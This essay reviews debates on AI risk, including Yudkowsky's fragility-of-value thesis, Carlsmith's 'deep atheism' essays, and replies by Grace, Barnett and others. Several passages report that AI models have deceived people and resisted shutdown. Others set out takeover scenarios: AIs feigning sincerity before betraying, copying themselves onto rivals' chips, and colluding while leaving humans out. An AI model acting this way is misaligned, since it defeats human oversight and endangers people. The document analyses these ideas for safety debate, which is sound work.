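If AIs won't become good by themselves, people will have to give them good values. Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that this must be done accurately, because without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" the future will contain almost nothing of worth. (Metamorals are, roughly, the standards people use when they revise their morals.) He would be happy with a galaxy of strange, nonhuman beings whose lives he could never understand, but he thinks that the wish for such a galaxy is itself a human value, and that such a galaxy will come about only if somebody who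 wants it can make it happen.

In each of Yudkowsky's examples, a mind lacks one part of human values. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. One that didn't care whether its feelings were about something real might enjoy the sensation of making discoveries without ever making one. A machine that didn't value conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky concludes that "a single blow" can shatter all value, though he adds that not every blow would.

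Yudkowsky doesn't think every intelligent being would develop boredom, even though trying new things is useful. He argues that an efficient agent explores only until further searching is no longer worthwhile, then repeats the best option it has found. Humans want novelty for its own sake, beyond what efficiency requires, and he sees this as an accident of how evolution built us.

These examples do not show that small errors in general are fatal. Carlsmith says the closest thing to a formal argument that they are comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a good measure often stops being good once people aim at it. For example, sweeter wild fruits usually contain more energy, so an animal that likes sweet things eats well. But someone who searches all possible substances for the sweetest will end up with an artificial sweetener that has practically no food value.

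Now let U be the true value of an outcome and V the value that a slightly mistaken AI gives it. In familiar situations, outcomes that score high on V also tend to score high on U. A superintelligence searches a far larger space, and the argument is that there the connection breaks down completely, so that

E[U | V is as high as possible] ≈ E[U].

On average, the outcome the AI likes best is worth no more than one picked at random. Yudkowsky thinks a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing, so he expects the AI's favourite outcome to be worth almost nothing too.

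Carlsmith says this is not airtight, and that someone needs to explain when and why the correlation fails. It need not fail just because it is imperfect. Suppose we measure U and V in standard deviations from their averages, and they follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9. Then outcomes that score 10 on V score 9 on U on average, and the harder the AI optimises V, the better things get. The fragility argument needs the relationship itself to collapse in the region that only a powerful optimiser can reach, as it did for sweetness. Whether this would happen with an AI's values depends on what the errors are. (If it happens for every small difference, it also threatens to condemn the values of most other human beings.)

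Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that Yudkowsky's examples show that value doesn't survive the complete loss of one of its components, but are little evidence about smaller errors. One could equally call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks human. But programs that learn from photographs to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might do so, just as someone writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. Grace suspects that writing down values from memory seemed closer to the plan in 2009, before deep learning. She also says that she can't describe any slight difference from human values that would be catastrophic.

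Grace's objection deals well with the examples but less well with the argument from extreme optimisation, as critics on LessWrong pointed out. A face generator produces typical faces, but a machine that maximises its values looks for the highest-scoring outcome it can find. That is more like searching for the image that a face detector rates as most face-like, which may look nothing like a person. The critics also said that nobody had doubted a superintelligence could learn what humans value, because the difficulty was always in making it care, though others remembered the early discussions differently. Whether Grace's analogy holds depends on how an AI would use what it has learned. Small errors may do little harm if it picks actions that resemble good human actions, but a lot if it searches all possible outcomes for the one that scores highest.

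### Does the case for AI risk need deep atheism?

The argument for fearing AI requires only one piece of deep atheism, the claim that intelligence will not reliably make an AI good before the AI can take control. Even that piece is in a weakened form, since it is about the machines people are likely to build rather than minds or nature in general. A religious believer could accept every step of the argument, thinking that God lets people build disastrous machines just as he lets them start wars. So could a moral realist who thinks that an AI might know the good and ignore it.

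*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares (September 2025), argues mostly at this lower level. Robin Hanson's review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, summarises the central argument as one about prediction. Someone watching natural selection shape our ancestors could not easily have foreseen that their descendants would like ice cream, sucralose and sex with contraception. Similarly, we can learn little from an AI's training about what it will want once it is far more powerful. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) reconstructs the rest of the argument, which is that training leaves the AI with a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce good behaviour, that the world it would most like is worthless to us, and that a superintelligence could take over and create that world.

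The book's argument fits Carlsmith's diagnosis but doesn't depend on it. The argument doesn't mention God or the cruelty of the universe, and the book ties its prediction to "anything remotely like current techniques". Yudkowsky has also said that the book "does not go very hard on the old Fragility of Value thesis", because he doesn't expect current methods to get close enough to human values for a near miss to be the problem. But the argument still draws on his older philosophy. The blogger segyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, traces the whole case to particular readings of the orthogonality thesis, and the case does need some version of that thesis, because otherwise the strange drives might sort themselves out as the AI got smarter. The book also presents evolution as a careless maker, as Yudkowsky's essays about nature do.

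Carlsmith is sympathetic to deep atheism and finds it plausible that AIs will have alien motives, yet he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, so the outlook alone does not settle how much to fear AI. He accepts for the sake of argument that value is fragile under extreme optimisation, but replies that we should not build AIs to optimise the universe. We should instead build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, which he thinks leaves more room for error. For example, an AI might be motivated by "schmonesty", an alien concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases, and still refuse to lie in all the cases that matter. Similarly, an image classifier can recognise unfamiliar cats without sharing our exact concept of a cat, even if the most cat-like image it could find would look bizarre to us. As far as Carlsmith knows, nobody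 has argued in comparable detail that this kind of obedience is fragile.

He admits that this leaves serious problems. An AI with an ambitious goal and a rule against lying may find a way to take over without lying. The goal will override a rule that is too weak, and a rule that is too strong may make the AI too cautious to be useful. He still calls it "extremely scary" to rely on powerful machines with alien motives.

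Experiments can now partly answer how far training can instil values, and the results so far are mixed. In late 2025, Carlsmith judged that fairly basic training had given AI models good habits, which carried over fairly well, though not perfectly, to situations somewhat unlike those in training. But models had also proved willing to deceive people and resist being shut down, mostly in pursuit of goals people can recognise, such as being helpful or finishing a task. He thinks that anyone who learns from the bad cases should learn from the good ones too. Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that none of these models was in a position to take over the world, and that they expect the worst failures from models that are. Still, the findings are direct evidence about whether AIs inherit human values, which a general view of nature or intelligence could not have provided.

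If Carlsmith is right that Yudkowsky came to fear AI because he had already learned to expect little from parents, institutions and the universe, that would explain the fear without refuting it. A doctor who once missed a case of meningitis may suspect it in every feverish child, and a particular child may still have it. But if she would have suspected it either way, her suspicion is almost no evidence until a lumbar puncture settles the matter. Similarly, people who fear AI mainly because Yudkowsky does should become less confident if they accept the diagnosis, while people who have examined the argument for themselves have no such reason to change their minds.

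## What outlooks leave more room for trust?

In *When "yang" goes wrong* (2024), the third essay of the series, Carlsmith worries about where deep atheism can lead. He thinks it is easy to move from mistrusting nature to wanting to master it, and then to wanting to become as much like God as possible. He reports that Yudkowsky wants to "eat the galaxies", meaning to fill them with living beings who can look about in wonder. Yudkowsky also thinks humanity will survive only if somebody uses AI to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all the GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it only to indicate roughly how much power the task would take, but anyone with that much power could also use it for many other things.

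People usually have good reasons to be wary of such power, since rulers are often ignorant and somebody else might rule better. But these reasons look weaker if people will one day be able to make themselves superintelligent. Suppose that you and Abraham Lincoln could both become as wise and well informed as you liked. Lincoln's better judgement would no longer be a reason to let him govern instead of you, because the two of you would differ only in your basic values, and most people trust their own values.

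In the simplest version of Yudkowsky's picture, every capable agent wants power, and a misaligned AI is a problem only because it wants power for the wrong ends. Carlsmith thinks this picture leaves out much of what people learned from Stalin. He also points out that an agent who would accept power if it could get it without acting unethically is very different from one who is trying to become a dictator.

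Mistrust leads people to seek control only if they also believe that things would go better with them in charge. A consistent deep atheist should have doubts about that too.

### Are other people paperclip maximisers?

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith applies to people the fragility of value, the claim that a powerful optimiser with slightly wrong values would create an almost worthless future. Some of Carlsmith's friends hold ethical views on which it would be fine to repeat the best possible experience forever, or to live inside a pleasant illusion. Yudkowsky considers such futures worthless. If these friends still held their views after careful reflection, they would be much like the paperclip maximiser from Yudkowsky's point of view.

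Carlsmith borrows a train analogy for moral disagreement from the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, all the lines follow the same route, so it doesn't matter which train you take. After that, one ends in Richmond and another in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, moral theories agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but they disagree in extreme cases. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They think in similar ways and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians would empty it.

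Carlsmith says that nobody has defended the convenient hypothesis that everyone would agree after enough reflection. A deep atheist should suspect it of being wishful thinking. Soares's description of a messy tangle of drives, which might sort itself out in many different ways, also seems to fit human minds quite well.

The same reasoning applies to a person's later self. Your values might shift a little when you read a book or fall in love, and if small differences in values are fatal, you can't trust the person you will be next year. You could trust only your present self to rule the universe, and your values would already have changed by the time you seized power.

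Carlsmith says this isn't Yudkowsky's view. But he argues that Yudkowsky's assumptions push in this direction, so anyone who wants to stop short of it has to weaken one of them or add a claim, such as that human values converge far enough. He doesn't think this is hard, and he expects that a great many people would make a much better future than a paperclip maximizer would.

*Deep atheism and AI risk* explains how Yudkowsky's trust in human values fits with the rest of his outlook. Nature is indifferent, but it produced creatures who care about things such as love and friendship. Someone who cares about these things has a reason to value intelligence that serves them, and to place some hope in other people who care about them too.

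Yudkowsky's trust in people also appears in his 2004 proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition". An AI would work out what idealised versions of people would want, and would act on this as far as those versions agreed. Yudkowsky imagines programmers who could impose their own idealised values on the world, and tells them to include everyone else's too. His reasons include fairness and not being a jerk.

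Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, asks why the circle should stop at humanity if AIs that matter morally already share the world by then. In the comments, Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, replied that people should keep their options open, since they can always hand over power later but may not be able to get it back. Carlsmith answered that the programmers could make the same argument for not sharing power with the rest of humanity. Dai said the cases differ because programmers who kept all the power would provoke conflict, since nobody else would trust them to share it later, and because small groups have a poor record of solving moral philosophy by themselves. These are good reasons for the programmers to include other people, but whether they also support including AIs depends on how much power the AIs already have.

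### A balance of power

Carlsmith thinks the comparison with humans shows that much of the danger comes from imagining any agent as dictator of the universe. People have never all shared the same values. They live together partly because of common norms, and partly because checks and balances spare them from finding out what their neighbours would do with absolute power. This makes the alignment problem look more like a problem about the balance of power than about values.

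He warns that this is less comforting than it sounds, since AI could upset the existing balance. Humans may not survive even if, as some people expect, there are many AIs with different values and none can take over. A world divided between AIs that make staples and AIs that make drawing pins might have no people in it. Yudkowsky expects such AIs to make deals with one another and leave humans out, because humans would have nothing to offer and no way to defend themselves. Carlsmith concludes that goodness needs enough power to protect itself, though it needn't have all the power.

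Carlsmith then considers what a fair balance would require of its members. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who are unusual only in spending their money on paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. If they honestly grew rich enough to turn most of the reachable universe into paperclips, while still respecting everyone's rights, Carlsmith would call this a catastrophic waste, but very different from killing people and taking what they own. An AI could therefore be tolerable to live alongside without wanting what we want, provided it respected other people's boundaries and did not end up owning nearly everything.

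Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who commented on Carlsmith's essay, accepts that people would probably fare badly if every powerful agent were indifferent to them. He rejects the stronger claim that each additional powerful agent who doesn't share our values makes us worse off. If human values differ as much as Carlsmith's argument supposes, the stronger claim would imply that ordinary population growth is bad for everyone already alive. Yet Barnett doubts that he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion, even though he would have more relative power on the less populated one.

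He says the same of a world with 8 billion humans and 72 billion AIs of roughly human ability, and of one with 8 billion humans and 8 billion AIs that are on average nine times as powerful. In either world, the average person's share of power is a tenth of what it would be among 8 billion humans alone, which is the same drop as when a population grows from 800 million to 8 billion.

Barnett is right that a smaller share of power need not make anyone poorer or less safe, since newcomers also trade and invent things. But new people arrive as babies who grow up among the people already here, depend on them for years and need the same air and food. Barnett accepts that the outcome could be bad if the AIs were warlike, stood outside human culture or formed a natural coalition against people. His objection also doesn't address Carlsmith's extreme case, because population growth has never given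 one person power over everybody else.

### Trusting God or the market

Other outlooks find something in the world that deserves trust. A theist trusts the creator. If a perfect God is the source of everything, then everything real is connected to goodness, even where people can't see how. Carlsmith notes that this trust needn't make anyone passive. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr thought that people are creatures, who must be humble, but also creators, who must resist evil. Carlsmith sees the appeal of having something trustworthy to rest in, and thinks that refusing such rest can be childish too.

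The deep atheist can grant that a perfect God would deserve this trust, but reply that the world doesn't look like the work of one. Theists often explain evil as a consequence of giving humans freedom, but animals burned in forest fires millions of years before humans existed. C. S. Lewis and the theologian David Bentley Hart suggest that demons with free will may have corrupted nature. This would reconcile the fires with a good God, but it gives someone who doubts that God exists no new reason to believe.

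Accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, trust competition and economic growth. Many of them think that growth has been good for people and that nobody has shown AI to be an exception. They can also point to the failures of central control, and Carlsmith says people have learned to be wary of planned economies and perfectly designed cities. He thinks the reasonable forms of accelerationism depend on where our actual economy would go if nobody restrained it. A deep atheist would answer that past growth happened while people needed one another's work, and that they may not need it once machines can do all of it.

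A few accelerationists seem to admire the process whatever it leads to. Carlsmith's main example is the philosopher Nick Land, who has sided with competition even if it wipes out humanity. Carlsmith asks such people what they would say if the Nazis proved strongest. Someone who answers that the Nazis would never win is making a prediction about strength and still judges strength by its results, while someone who would side with the Nazis if they won is worshipping strength itself. Carlsmith also points out that, on current physics, the universe's eventual winner is probably empty space, which would win without anyone's support.

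### Does goodness have a strength of its own?

Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is among the best-known arguments against trusting competition. He names the process after Moloch, a god to whom parents in the Bible sacrificed their children, because competitors sacrifice what they value in order to win. (Rationalists are fond of such names. LessWrong's *Eldritch Analogies* also lists Azathoth, Yudkowsky's "blind idiot god" of evolution.)

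Alexander thinks a central authority can stop destructive competition but may turn out to be another Stalin, while without one people get stuck in traps that none of them can escape alone. In the passages Carlsmith quotes, Alexander ends up wanting to install a "Gardener" over the whole universe to optimise it for human values. The Gardener would end competition by winning it permanently, and everything would then depend on whether the Gardener deserved trust.

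Yet Alexander also has a hope that Yudkowsky lacks. He calls the kind and tolerant side of civilisation Elua, after a god of flowers and free love, and observes that Elua has somehow survived while its enemies keep failing. Carlsmith suggests three possible explanations. Free societies attract talented people, as when German scientists ended up working on the American atomic bomb instead of Hitler's. Secure rights save resources that people would otherwise spend on fighting. And evolution shaped what humans love partly by what helped them succeed, so it would be odd if the things we love were always weak. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, argues that Alexander is still too pessimistic, and that niceness can win if people are even slightly unselfish.

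A deep atheist will ask whether this strength would last. Agents benefit from cooperating when they have roughly comparable power and need each other, and advanced AI might change that. In the comments on *Being nicer than Clippy*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a person who wants allies has to be charming or share the gains, but an AI could make more copies of itself, or take over its rivals' chips and run copies there. He adds that few humans can fake sincerity for years and then betray everyone at the right moment, but an AI might be patient enough. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied to part of this argument. He suggested that two AIs that can't verify each other's intentions could together build a third, designed to carry out their agreement, and gradually hand over their resources to it.

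Shulman's scheme might keep the peace between AIs, but it gives humans nothing to bargain with. Carlsmith hopes that during important stages on the way to very advanced AI, humans and AIs will still be close enough in power for both to benefit from fair dealing. This hope seems reasonable but is much more modest than Alexander's image of a terrifying god who leaves too little of his opponents to bury.

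### A universe that permits safe places

Michael Nielsen's "optimistic cosmism" starts from much the same view of the universe as deep atheism. Nielsen accepts that the laws of physics aren't obviously friendly, but he is struck by how much they allow. Small physical systems such as human beings can do mathematics, discover simple theories that explain a great deal and use them to make their surroundings safer. Living things can repair and reproduce themselves. Immune systems, courts and armies can help keep a limited region, such as a city, safe for a limited time. Several billion people will live past seventy, learn to read and have enough to eat for most of their lives. We can easily imagine universes in which nobody could understand or control anything, and Nielsen thinks we take for granted that ours is different.

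Carlsmith admits in a footnote that only a universe friendly enough to contain thinkers will have anyone in it to wonder whether it is friendly. We are still lucky, but this makes our luck weaker evidence that the universe is friendly.

A deep atheist can agree with nearly all of it and still reply that safe places can exist but nothing guarantees they will last. The knowledge that lets people build a hospital also lets them build a hydrogen bomb. Nielsen takes this problem seriously because of Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", roughly that many civilisations will eventually discover a technology that destroys them. If all or most of them do, the safe places are temporary, and Nielsen counts believing this as a form of deep atheism. He says that the prospect of superintelligence is testing his habitual optimism. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore more about how long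 people can keep their part of the universe safe than about what the universe is like.

### Love without trust

Carlsmith sets out his own position in *Loving a world you don't trust*. He accepts much of the deep atheist's view of nature and intelligence, but he thinks it's best to decide case by case how much to trust something. Moral anti-realism is his best guess by far, though he is less sure of it than some deep atheists are. If moral truths do exist, he wants people to be in a position to notice and respond.

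Carlsmith disagrees with many deep atheists about what should follow from mistrust. Predicting how something will behave doesn't settle whether to love it, revere it or be loyal to it. A mother may love her five-year-old son and still not let him handle the family's money, and a climber can find a mountain beautiful while knowing that it would kill her.

Carlsmith turns to the Christian writer G. K. Chesterton for an account of loyalty to the world. Chesterton compared the world to a family's fortress rather than a boarding house in Brighton that we leave when it gets miserable. Carlsmith finds the same loyalty in Prior Walter, the hero of *Angels in America*, who is dying of AIDS in the 1980s. In heaven, angels tell Prior that death would be a mercy, but he asks for more life and goes back to earth, even though his illness comes back as he leaves.

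Carlsmith calls this outlook humanism and pictures it as people around a campfire in an uncaring dark, taking responsibility for the fire and learning to see further out. Despite the name, he thinks non-humans, even misaligned ones, could be humanists. Humanists can hate what is bad without looking for something sacred in it. Carlsmith says the right response to some things, such as smallpox, is to destroy them.

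Carlsmith also has what he calls an "existential positive" attitude, meaning reverence or affirmation towards reality as a whole. He explains it by contrasting two writers who both saw humanity as tiny and alone in a vast universe. The horror writer H. P. Lovecraft thought it merciful that people can't put together everything they know, because the full picture would drive them mad or send them fleeing into a new dark age. The astronomer Carl Sagan looked at the same universe with wonder. Carlsmith places people for whom reality as a whole is blank between the two. His example is a speaker at a student atheist club who proposed ultimate frisbee as a replacement for religion. Carlsmith puts himself at Sagan's end and thinks Yudkowsky and Herzog are often there too.

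One difficulty with revering reality as a whole is that it includes cancer and genocide. Carlsmith concedes that people mostly revere particular parts of it, such as music or the stars, and that no one should love hell as it is. His reverence is therefore conditional, and may no longer be directed at reality as a whole. He answers that reverence is more than a judgment of how much good the world contains. A loyal parent, for example, sees a child's faults as clearly as anyone and stays. The attitude is recognisable, but his answer gives someone who feels nothing towards the universe little reason to adopt it.

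Wonder also gives nobody a reason to expect less danger from AI. Carlsmith's doubt about anti-realism could lower the estimated danger a little, since moral truth might influence smart machines, but this doubt is a belief about the world and has nothing to do with wonder. Two people with the same evidence about an AI should give the same probability that it will try to seize power, even if one shares Lovecraft's horror and the other Sagan's delight.

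The attitude could still affect what happens, because people act on it. Someone who agrees with Lovecraft that it is better not to know may never examine the AI closely. Carlsmith also stresses that people are part of the reality they are judging, so they partly determine how good it turns out to be. If they deal fairly with AIs with different values, some of those AIs may have more reason to cooperate. But acting on love can also make things worse, as when Treadwell's love for the bears led him to live among them without mace or a fence.
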